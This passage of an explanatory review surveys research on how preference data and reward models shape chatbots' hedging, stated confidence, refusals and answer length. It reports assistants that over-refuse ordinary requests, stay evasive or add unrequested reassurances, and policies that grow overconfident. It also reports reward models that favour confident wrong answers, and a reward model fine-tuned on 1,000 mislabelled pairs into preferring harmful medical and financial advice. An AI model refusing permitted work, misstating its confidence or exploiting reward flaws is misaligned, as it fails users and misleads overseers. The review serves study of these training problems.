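Another group of raters scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, with instructions to use whatever criteria they thought important. Their scores correlated at 0.68 with a third group's ratings of how assertive the answers were. They gave the cautious style the lowest scores.

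This suggests that raters like assertive answers, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive. Their cautious answers could also be bad in other ways. When someone asked for a sloe gin recipe, a model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin. A rater who marked this down may have minded the missing recipe much more than the tone.

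Hosking and colleagues offer some early evidence that reinforcement learning adds to the effect. Among answers with the same quality rating, raters judged Llama 2's more assertive than those of Cohere's Command 52B. Llama 2's developers used reinforcement learning on preference data, while Cohere fine-tuned its model on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues say a proper test would start from the same base model.

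### Preferences for a confidence score

Reward models can also prefer a form of confidence that raters have hardly ever judged. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and added a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then compared otherwise identical copies of an answer, one with a random score between 7 and 10 and the other with a random score between 0 and 3. They tested ArmoRM, which labelled most of the Skywork collection, and the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO.

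Both models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score. This is sensible for a good answer, but they also did so for answers labelled as rejected in the benchmark. When Leng and colleagues gave the preferred answer low confidence and the rejected one high confidence, both models chose the rejected answer much more often than without the scores.

Raters probably didn't teach the models this preference directly, because preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores. The models may have extended a preference for confident wording to numbers, or learned from ordinary text that a higher score usually means something better. Either way, the preference goes beyond the raters' choices. But the result is weaker evidence about how these models treat "possibly" or "I think", because it concerns numbers and it is odd for a chatbot to end an answer with "Confidence: 2".

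#### Does the reward make the policy overconfident?

Leng and colleagues also found that policies reported higher confidence after training with PPO or DPO. On a multiple-choice test, the models' confidence scores varied widely before this training and were mostly high afterwards. In their own experiments, standard PPO generally made answers more accurate but increased the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

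They suggest that the reward models' preference for high confidence scores may explain the overconfidence. This can't be the whole explanation for standard PPO, because its training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores and the policy would rarely have written one for the reward model to reward. PPO may have made the policy more assertive in general, which then raised the confidence score it gave when asked.

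In two other training runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. One run used the original reward model and the other used a corrected version. The policy trained with the corrected version stated confidence that matched its accuracy more closely. So the reward model's preference contributes to the overconfidence when confidence scores appear in training.

To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues added high and low confidence scores to answers in existing preference data, so they needed no new ratings. They trained the model to score a preferred answer higher when its stated confidence was high, and a rejected answer higher when its stated confidence was low. The corrected model did score rejected answers higher when they stated low confidence.

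Their second method leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2·(r − a)·(s − 0.5).

Here r is the score of the answer with the confidence statement removed, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point below average, a stated confidence of 0.9 lowers its reward by 0.8, and a stated confidence of 0.1 raises it by the same amount. For an answer one point above average, these effects reverse. The policy therefore gets a higher reward when it expresses low confidence in answers that the reward model scores below average.

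Both methods improved the match between confidence and accuracy without a general loss of accuracy. So a reward can favour expressed uncertainty where it is appropriate, and training on preferences need not produce overconfidence. Neither method checks the facts, so if the reward model gives a wrong answer a high score, both encourage the policy to be confident in it.

### How few labels can change a reward model

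The InstructGPT explanation assumes that instructions to raters can shift the labels enough to change what the reward model prefers. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show that a small number of labels can change a reward model's preferences, although they studied harmful advice rather than expressed uncertainty. They took two recent reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and fine-tuned them on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice labelled in favour of the harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, both models chose the sound answer in nearly every test pair. Afterwards, the Llama-based model chose the harmful answer in 86–97% of pairs from subjects it had not been fine-tuned on, while its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points.

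OpenAI's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for the InstructGPT reward model, so an instruction that changed the ranking for 3% of them would affect about 1,000 prompts. The comparison makes the InstructGPT explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. It also overstates the case, because Puri and Prakash's pairs came after the original training and all pushed in one direction, while OpenAI's would have been mixed with many others.

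The experiment also shows how hedging can become correlated with the labels by accident. A language model wrote the answers, and Puri and Prakash varied the amount of hedging independently of the label so that the reward model couldn't use hedging to recognize harmful advice. Individual pairs can still differ in how much they hedge. In their printed financial example, the harmful answer says that the user "might want to" delay pension saving and that a missed year or two is "unlikely to matter much", while the sound answer says "You should start". A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to prefer hedging along with bad advice.

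The printed example from their control experiment leans the other way, against hedging. Both answers give sound medical advice, and the label favours the politer one. The rejected answer contains "It might be useful to consider", "in many cases", "generally" and "usually", while the preferred answer is warmer and more direct. Training on pairs like this would teach the reward model to penalize hedging. It could also encourage vagueness, since Puri and Prakash noticed that the politer answers tended to leave out specifics such as possible causes. Two examples can't show whether the 1,000 pairs in each set favour or penalize hedging on average, but they illustrate how a label for one quality can also reward or punish another, even when the people preparing the data are trying to avoid it.

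The fine-tuning also changed the scale of the scores. In the Llama-based model, sound answers averaged 37 points more than harmful ones before the control training and 3 points more after it, although the model still scored the sound answer higher in about 90% of pairs. Score gaps can therefore differ greatly between reward models that rank answers mostly the same way. This is another reason to interpret cautiously the 5.9-point gap between plain and uncertain replies in Zhou and colleagues' test. It would be fairer to compare that gap with others from the same reward model, such as the gap between naming the right capital and naming a wrong one.

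### Which kinds of hedging earn a higher score

The results conflict much less once the different kinds of hedging are separated.

| Kind of hedging | Who or what judged it | Instructions to raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no one answer", then several possibilities | OpenAI's raters and the InstructGPT reward model | Reward epistemic humility | Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it was rewarded |
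| Many unspecific points | Reward models and the researchers who designed the test | No known instruction about hedging | Reward models favoured it much more often than the researchers did |
| "I'm not sure" in a short factual answer | OpenAssistant's reward model and the five that Fein and colleagues tested | No raters judged these answers | Lower scores |
| Cautious, uncertain tone | Workers on Prolific | Use your own criteria | Lowest quality ratings in the study by Hosking and colleagues |
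| Low confidence score | The two models that Leng and colleagues tested | No raters judged these answers | Lower scores |

Reward models show a clear preference only for vague answers, which need not express any uncertainty. The cannonball answer was both vague and uncertain, so OpenAI's raters may have liked its vagueness, its uncertainty or neither. If people call both kinds of answer hedged, a real preference for vagueness could easily be mistaken for a preference for uncertainty.

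InstructGPT is the only case in the table where raters are known to have been told to reward humility. It is also the only one that concerns lists of possible answers, so we can't tell whether the instruction or the kind of hedging explains its result. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same pairs of answers, some with a single "I think", and show the instruction to only one group. If the instruction matters, that group should choose the hedged answers more often, and a reward model trained on its choices should score them higher.

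### When expressed uncertainty is useful

Raters who mark down "I'm not sure" in a comparison might still want a chatbot to say it when it is unsure. Zhou and colleagues tested how people use expressions like this in a game about obscure capital cities. A fictional assistant called Marvin gave an answer, and participants decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. Each version of the game had 25 participants, all in the United States.

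In an initial version without points, participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's answer. They relied on 86% of plain statements, 89% of expressions of certainty and about 10% of expressions of uncertainty. Reliance on milder expressions fell in between, at 44% for "I think it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". Plain statements came across as almost fully confident, so a policy that learns to leave out "I'm not sure" will sound certain to people even if its answers contain no expressions of certainty.

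Participants made the correct decision 97% of the time when Marvin's expressed certainty always matched its correctness. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Their accuracy was 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the later rounds, when Marvin's certainty matched its correctness again. Needless uncertainty did less lasting damage. In a group that saw five right answers with uncertain wording, accuracy fell to 66% in the early rounds but recovered to 98%.

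The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. The participants also had almost nothing but the wording to go on, since they were unlikely to know the capitals. The game measured how useful the expressions were, not whether participants liked them, but most people would presumably prefer the version of Marvin that helped them decide correctly 97% of the time. A rater who sees one answer at a time can't discover that benefit, because people need to see many answers to learn whether they can trust the chatbot's uncertainty.

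## Refusals, warnings and evasive answers

A refusal goes further than "I'm not sure" because it gives the user no answer. People tend to dislike refusals when they rate replies to their own questions, and PRISM's participants gave lower ratings to both refusals and disclaimers. Yet in 2022 Anthropic found that an assistant it had trained on human choices refused too often. The raters had rewarded evasive answers, apparently because of what Anthropic had asked them to choose.

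### Raters who chose the more harmful answer

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate rating tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. The other answer was then treated as the better one in training. Before a final round of data collection, the tasks had produced about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

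Suppose a worker asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and one answer is "I can't answer that" while the other explains why breaking in would be wrong. Neither is harmful, but the task doesn't let the worker say which refusal is better. Only the explanation contains anything to object to, so the worker may well pick it as the more harmful, and the evasive answer then counts as preferred. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences from the data, which would have removed some of these pairs. In other pairs one answer really was harmful, and even the most curt refusal was rightly labelled less harmful. The label doesn't show in either case that the worker liked evasion.

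The chat also continued from whichever answer the worker chose, so conversations in the harmlessness task tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believed this made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others have raters choose the better answer instead. One likely problem is that the data contained few conversations in which the model declined a bad request and then went back to being useful.

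Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Their introduction says this was ultimately because crowdworkers rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs, which sounds as if the workers preferred evasiveness. Later they attribute the problem to the task, writing that simply asking for the more harmless answer "likely produced a significant amount of data favoring evasiveness". A footnote adds that asking for the more harmful answer may also have caused the problem. They did not test either explanation experimentally.

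On harmless questions, the reward model trained on both tasks did not favour evasion. It made three confident mistakes on a test written by Anthropic's researchers, each time scoring a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an apology and a suggestion to use Google. The researchers also wrote the answers, so the answers may have been unlike anything in the training data. Still, a reward model that generally favoured evasive answers would have made the opposite mistake.

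### Asking for explained refusals

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic gave the workers who compared finished models a new instruction to choose the more thoughtful and transparent answer over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. Under this instruction, the older assistant's lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful became much smaller. The older assistant's harmlessness score also fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it became increasingly evasive.

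The ratings therefore seem to have followed the instruction. But Anthropic had also switched from MTurk and Upwork workers to Surge AI workers, and had changed the models, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. The new ratings are also no better than the old ones as evidence of what the workers themselves preferred, because Anthropic had told them to mark evasive answers down.

Anthropic then trained a new assistant without any human labels for harm. A language model chose the less harmful of two answers according to 16 written principles, one of which was to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The resulting assistant was virtually never evasive. The new labels probably helped, but before reinforcement learning Anthropic had also trained the policy on answers that a model had revised to be harmless, and those were rarely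 evasive. The policy may therefore have produced few evasive answers for the new reward model to score.

The new assistant developed a different kind of caution when it was trained for too long. It responded too harshly to harmful requests or added stock reassurances, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The harm labels came from a language model, so raters did not directly cause this by rewarding reassurance in answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues describe it as over-optimization. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but they judged this only by reading the answers.

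Less confident labels also helped. In one version, the language model reasoned in writing before choosing, then gave its choice a probability close to 100%. The policy trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers, and limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% led to better ones. A 60% preference implies a score gap less than a tenth as large as a 99% preference does, so the limit left much smaller gaps for policy training to amplify.

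Instructions to a judging model can also explicitly require caution. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the prompt for judging harmlessness asks whether an answer gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". The plain answer about paracetamol and ibuprofen could easily fail this test, and adding a general disclaimer would make it more likely to pass. If a reward model learned from such judgments, its preference for disclaimers would come from the prompt.

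### Refusals in seven preference datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, without specifying them in advance. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. For each dataset, they then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each difference from about four of 32 reusable features.

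A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature was strong, and another checked the description against 300 other pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimated how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count is held constant. Holding word count constant matters for refusals because they are usually short.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points | Share of pairs with the feature |
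|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Disclaimers and other noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
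| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |

The other two datasets, Community Alignment and a collection of Reddit comments, have no clear refusal feature. The effect sizes are also not fully comparable, because for PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each message, which makes every effect look larger.

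In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, refusals of violent or illegal requests tend to win and answers that deflect tend to lose, which reflects the dataset's two tasks. Refusals lose in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where people judged replies to their own messages. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, strongly favours refusing harmful requests. We would expect this pattern if the task mattered more than the raters' taste, but the requests also differ. A crowdworker paid to ask about a bank robbery and a visitor who wants an erotic story could react differently to a refusal, whatever their instructions.

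Raters can also prefer advice that recommends caution, even if they dislike caution in the chatbot's own behavior. In Community Alignment, answers that recommended traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority had a win rate 17 percentage points higher. Movva and colleagues warn against taking such results at face value. In the same dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions.

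#### What Arena's voters wanted

Among the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, voters almost always chose the answer that complied, even when it was toxic. Most of the printed examples are requests for sexual or disturbing fiction, but the feature is broader than that. It was active in 16% of pairs, while a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. The 31-point penalty therefore includes other unhelpful answers, and probably refusals of harmless requests, which voters had good reason to dislike.

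Some voters seemed to want the content itself. Avoiding sexual descriptions lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, and this effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. But another feature, which they describe as producing explicit content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only one point. The evidence that voters dislike refusals is much stronger than the evidence that they like toxic answers in general.

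Movva and colleagues then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the Arena votes. It chose the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard benchmark. A model that ignored safety would have scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so this one had learned to prefer unsafe answers. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on mathematics or following instructions.

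The 37% safety gain reported in the paper's abstract is a rise of 37 percentage points in a reward model's accuracy, and the model was still wrong more than half the time. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the new reward, so its effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

The swap replaced what voters chose with what the researchers thought they should have chosen, rather than correcting a mistake in recording the votes. That may be the right decision for a developer, but the resulting reward model is more cautious because of a policy, not because of its raters. In Arena's chatbot ranking, the same swap would move 16 of the 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain 112 points and overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

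### Which refusals people mind least

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate different ways of refusing. The 20 questions were neutral, and each came with either a benign or a malicious motive. For example, one participant might ask how to make fire without matches for a camping trip, and another might ask the same question to destroy evidence. Participants played the assigned role, read an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance, and rated it on seven-point scales.

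The answers ranged from full compliance to a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that". The types in between were refusals with an explanation, redirections to a safer topic, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. A partly compliant answer gives general information without useful details and doesn't mention that anything was left out.

The table gives average ratings, calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper.

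| Type of answer | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethically appropriate, benign motive | Ethically appropriate, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

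Participants clearly preferred partial compliance to the other ways of refusing. Across both motives, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points compared with full compliance, while direct refusal lowered it by 3.45. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes earlier user studies, which also generally found that people prefer an explanation and alternatives to a bare denial.

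For three of the four kinds of refusal that Zheng and colleagues studied, participants with malicious motives were more satisfied on average than those with benign ones. For the fourth, partial compliance, there was no difference. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. Zheng and colleagues based that conclusion on individual coefficients from a regression that includes a term for whether the answer suited the motive. The motive and the type of answer already determine that term, so the coefficients can't be interpreted separately, only as sums, which give the averages in the table.

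Participants rated full compliance as the most appropriate answer even when their own motive was malicious. But the researchers had checked that no answer contained harmful content, and the questions included how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Explaining vaccines to someone who plans a misleading speech probably does little harm. The study is good evidence that people dislike refusals of ordinary questions, but we can infer little from it about how they would judge real help with a crime.

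Participants may also have liked partial compliance partly because they didn't notice what it left out. They rated it about as transparent as a refusal with an explanation, although it conceals that it is withholding information. Some might change their rating if they found out, so this may not be their considered preference. The answers probably also differed greatly in length, and the analysis did not adjust for that.

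#### How reward models rank the same answers

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o judge the same kinds of answers, with the user's motive stated in the prompt. For the neutral questions, most of the models ranked full or partial compliance higher when the motive was benign, and direct or explained refusals higher when it was malicious. Partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked way of refusing, and several models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Participants in the malicious role rated their satisfaction with partial compliance at 4.1 and with direct refusal at 2.4.

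The reward models did not always favour refusals. On another 440 questions, which looked harmful but could be innocent in context, two of the five models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

Part of the mismatch arises because the participants and the reward model rated different things. A participant playing a blackmailer rated how well the answer satisfied a blackmailer, while the reward model scored an answer to someone who had just announced a plan for blackmail. Developers would not want those two ratings to agree. A fairer comparison would ask people who are not playing the user, but who know the user's motive, to judge the answers.

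The training data may explain why reward models so rarely favor partial answers. Two of the five are Skywork models, and Skywork labeled about 8% of its training pairs by the rule that harmful requests should be refused and harmless ones answered. A reward model that learned this rule would switch between favoring refusals and favoring full answers as soon as the motive changed. The rule is only a plausible cause, because it applied to such a small share of the data.

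### From harmful requests to harmless ones

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Nothing in these datasets suggests that raters wanted it, and Anthropic asked raters for the opposite in its helpfulness task. The most likely explanation is that reward models and policies extend raters' preference about harmful requests to harmless ones that look similar.

The best evidence comes from the first Anthropic paper. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained mostly on harmlessness therefore tends to choose the less helpful answer to an ordinary request. Training on a mixture of both largely solved this for the reward model, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. The policy was still evasive on controversial questions.

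Amplification could account for that. Suppose raters prefer a refusal 95% of the time when a request is harmful and 5% of the time when it is harmless. Suppose 60% of the requests on some sensitive subject are harmful, and the reward model can't distinguish them from the harmless ones. It should then learn that raters prefer a refusal 59% of the time on this subject, which is correct on average. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 38. A policy that initially refused half of these requests would end up refusing 97%, including nearly all of the harmless ones. If only 40% of the requests were harmful, the same training would lead the policy to refuse 3% and answer nearly all of the harmful ones.

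In this example, the raters make few mistakes and have no general preference for evasive answers. Over-refusal occurs because the reward model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the policy turns a slight average preference for refusal into near-certain refusal. Better recognition of harmful requests would help more than asking raters to like refusals less. The example also fits the assistant that stayed evasive after one objectionable request, since a harmless message in such a conversation would look like the messages in the harmlessness data.

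The same process can make a model too permissive. The reward model trained on Arena votes learned from voters' dislike of refusals, and then scored unsafe answers above safe ones on a benchmark the voters never saw.

Developers can also score refusals separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores for harmless prompts, one from a Skywork reward model for helpfulness and one from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the answer is a refusal. This method is based on the assumption that a general reward model will not reliably prevent over-refusal. Another judging prompt in the paper counts answers that hedge or omit key details as soft refusals, so it would penalize the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues recommend.

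### Refusing against users' wishes

Users' dislike of a refusal does not show that the refusal was wrong. Someone who wants help with blackmail will rate a refusal poorly, and the victim doesn't get to rate it. Training only on users' ratings therefore leaves out everyone else the answer could affect. On this view, a reward model that scores refusals higher than users do may be working as its developer intended.

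This argument is sound for requests that could do serious harm, but it doesn't justify refusing to explain how vaccines work or giving evasive answers. Explaining a refusal reveals no more dangerous information than saying "I can't answer that", and in Zheng and colleagues' study even participants with malicious motives found explained refusals more satisfying and more appropriate.

Partial compliance satisfies people more than an explained refusal and can be just as safe if it leaves out the dangerous details. But Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that is open about why it declines, and a deliberately vague answer hides the refusal. A developer could avoid this conflict by having the assistant give the general information and say plainly what it left out. Zheng and colleagues did not test that version, so it isn't clear how much of the higher rating would remain.

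## What happens when the length preference is removed

Length is easier to measure than caution or vagueness, and researchers have developed many methods for removing the length preference from a reward model. Experiments with these methods also test where the preference comes from. If training created it, removing it should do no harm, but if longer answers give raters something they want, removing it should make answers worse.

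Whether removing the length preference makes a reward model worse depends on how researchers measure its performance. Many use RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two existing answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on this benchmark, and 90% of the time on its hardest chat questions. A reward model can therefore score higher by favouring shorter answers, without judging content any better. If removing the length preference doesn't lower a model's RewardBench score, this shows that the benchmark's labels don't favour longer answers, but not whether raters do.

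### Three ways to remove length

#### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang and colleagues correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They assume each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they score a large set of answers and fit a smooth curve to the average score at each length. They then subtract the curve from the scores. If 400-word answers average 0.8 points more than 200-word answers, a 400-word answer now ranks above a 200-word answer only if its original score was more than 0.8 points higher.

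This method treats the whole average difference in reward between long and short answers as bias, which is right only if they are equally good on average, as Huang and colleagues assume. If longer answers are better on average, the method lowers scores they deserve, as the adjustments to Arena's votes can.

The correction raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by 2.93 points on average, and the worst-affected model lost about one point. Subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bonus increased the average gain to 3.14 points. Removing more than the whole bias shouldn't help unless the benchmark favours short answers, so part of the gain probably comes from the benchmark.

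A comparison with Chatbot Arena is more informative, because its voters favour longer answers. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank chatbots, then compared the results with Arena's August 2024 ranking, which was not adjusted for length. Correcting the reward models for length brought six of the eight rankings closer to the voters' ranking and moved two further away. This suggests most of these reward models gave length considerably more weight than the voters did, at least when comparing whole chatbots.

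Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. The resulting models gave answers 15–24% shorter than models trained with the original scores, and scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher on average across eight benchmarks whose answers a program can check. These benchmarks don't depend on a judge's taste, so the gains are good evidence that the original scores had made the models somewhat worse. Win rates also rose by 7 to 10 points on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges answers to 805 instructions. Because this version discounts longer answers, it can't fully show what users lose when answers get shorter.

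#### Fitting the curve during training

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) remove the length preference during reward model training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second network to predict its scores from answer length alone. The reward model then continues to train on people's choices, with a penalty whenever its scores correlate with the second network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, so the second can track any length preference that remains.

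The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Such a reward would push a policy less strongly to keep lengthening its answers than the straight-line reward in the earlier extrapolation example.

Zhao and colleagues used Anthropic's 2022 dataset, so they could check the reward models against people's choices. The table compares reward models trained with the standard method and with theirs, built on each of two language models.

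| Test pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, standard → length removed | Gemma2-9B, standard → length removed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 67.3% |
| Longer answer preferred | 80.7% → 73.6% | 80.9% → 69.1% |
| Shorter answer preferred | 56.9% → 65.7% | 47.6% → 66.4% |

Removing the length preference changed overall accuracy by less than a point in either direction, which could be chance with about 5,000 test pairs. Yet length helps predict these choices, since the longer answer won 58% of the time. The standard reward models may have relied on length so heavily that the extra mistakes cancelled the benefit. The retrained models may also have learned to recognize the content that made longer answers better, making length unnecessary as a cue.

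GPT-4 didn't rate the shorter answers worse either. Zhao and colleagues used each Qwen reward model to pick the best of eight answers. Removing length made the chosen answers 16% shorter, and their win rate against the starting model, unadjusted for length, rose from 73.8% to 76.4%. With Gemma, the answers were 31% shorter and the win rate rose from 65.8% to 67.8%. These gains are small, but GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so a real loss of quality should have been easy to see. Zhao and colleagues still leave open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones.

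#### Training on rewritten pairs

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) tried to separate length from content by rewriting answers. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write versions of each answer with the same content at a different length, and others with worse content at the same length.

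They then checked whether a reward model changed its choice when only the length changed. They classified a pair as biased if this happened in more than half of its comparisons, and 47% of pairs were biased. For these pairs, they shortened the original winner to the loser's length and labelled the loser as the better answer. They also trained the reward model to prefer each original answer to the version with worse content.

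The new labels come from cases where the reward model switched its preference after a pair was rewritten, and Kim and colleagues did not ask people to judge the rewritten pairs. If GPT-4o-mini cut a useful example while shortening an answer, switching to the other answer could be correct. A reward model that chooses almost at random would also switch often, even without a length bias.

Kim and colleagues' retrained reward model was right on 50.6% of RewardBench pairs, and the original on 48.6%. Both did about as well as guessing, so the original had no real accuracy to lose, and the scores are weak evidence for the conclusion that the method doesn't reduce general performance. On Arena pairs in which people had chosen a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. This shows that the strong preference for length was gone, but not that the reward model could recognize a good short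 answer.

The trained policies are better evidence for the method. The policy trained with the retrained reward model wrote answers that were 45% shorter and won 32.6% of comparisons with Llama 2's 7B chat model, up from 28.5%. The same experiment included ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length and discards the length output. ODIN's policy wrote answers of similar length but won only 11.3%. Short answers can therefore be much better or much worse depending on what else raises the reward, and a reward model that does no better than guessing on a benchmark can still train an improved policy.

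### When people wanted the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that removing the length preference for every question goes too far, because some questions call for longer answers than others. They trained reward models on WebGPT using the original pairs, the length-balanced pairs that Singhal and colleagues introduced, ODIN, and their own method, which scores quality and length separately and learns from the question how much length should count.

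| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when the longer answer was preferred | Errors when the shorter answer was preferred | Average length of policy's answers | Policy's wins and losses against the standard policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
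| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on what Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive data, meaning pairs in which the preferred answer was not the shorter one. A reward model that favours length will do well on such pairs whatever the question, and it must lose most of that advantage when the preference is removed. A model that ignored length and was right 60% of the time on every kind of pair would get 40% of these pairs wrong, so most of the increase follows from the definition.

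Overall accuracy fell by 3.2 points with balancing and 4.3 with ODIN, which is better evidence that these corrections do real harm. The adaptive method did slightly better than standard training, even though its scores had almost no overall correlation with length. The correct weight on length therefore seems to vary between questions, so applying the same correction to every question discards something useful.

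The policies' results fit this explanation. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with balanced pairs lost to the standard one much more often than it won. It won 20% of comparisons and lost 56% on the length-sensitive questions, and won 30% and lost 34% on the others. If Bu and colleagues used the same split as before, the balanced policy did worst on the questions where people had chosen the longer answer. That would be unlikely if those choices had nothing to do with the questions. However, the judge was a language model. Balancing also did much more than stop answers from getting longer, since this policy's answers were much shorter than the starting model's average of 198 tokens.

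The loss of accuracy also depends on the dataset. Bu and colleagues tested the same reward models on technical questions from Stack and on the Anthropic data that Zhao and colleagues used. On Stack, balancing lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 54.2%. On the Anthropic data, accuracy barely changed, from 63.4% to 63.3%, although balancing removed only about half of the correlation with length. Both studies found almost no loss of accuracy on Anthropic's conversations. On WebGPT and Stack, where people ask for explanations, length seems more closely tied to what they value.

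However, a reward model can lose accuracy on existing answers without training a worse policy. Singhal and colleagues' balanced reward model also lost accuracy on Stack, but it trained a better policy than the standard model did.

### When another bias takes over

Removing length from a reward can also change features that researchers didn't intend to change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They use "audit set" to mean the existing answers on which researchers measure a bias.

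They define a feature as spurious if it says nothing more about an answer's expected true quality once the prompt and the other measured features are known:

E[R | prompt, other features] does not depend on the feature,

where R is true quality and the average is over the audit set. The definition depends on what researchers measure. If longer answers in the set contain more information and nobody measures information, length counts as relevant. If they add a good measure of information, length may become spurious, although neither the answers nor the raters have changed. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that features like length may count as relevant for this reason, and describe the definition as conservative.

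They then classify the outcomes of removing a spurious feature by comparing policies trained with the original and corrected rewards.

| True quality of the policy's answers | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
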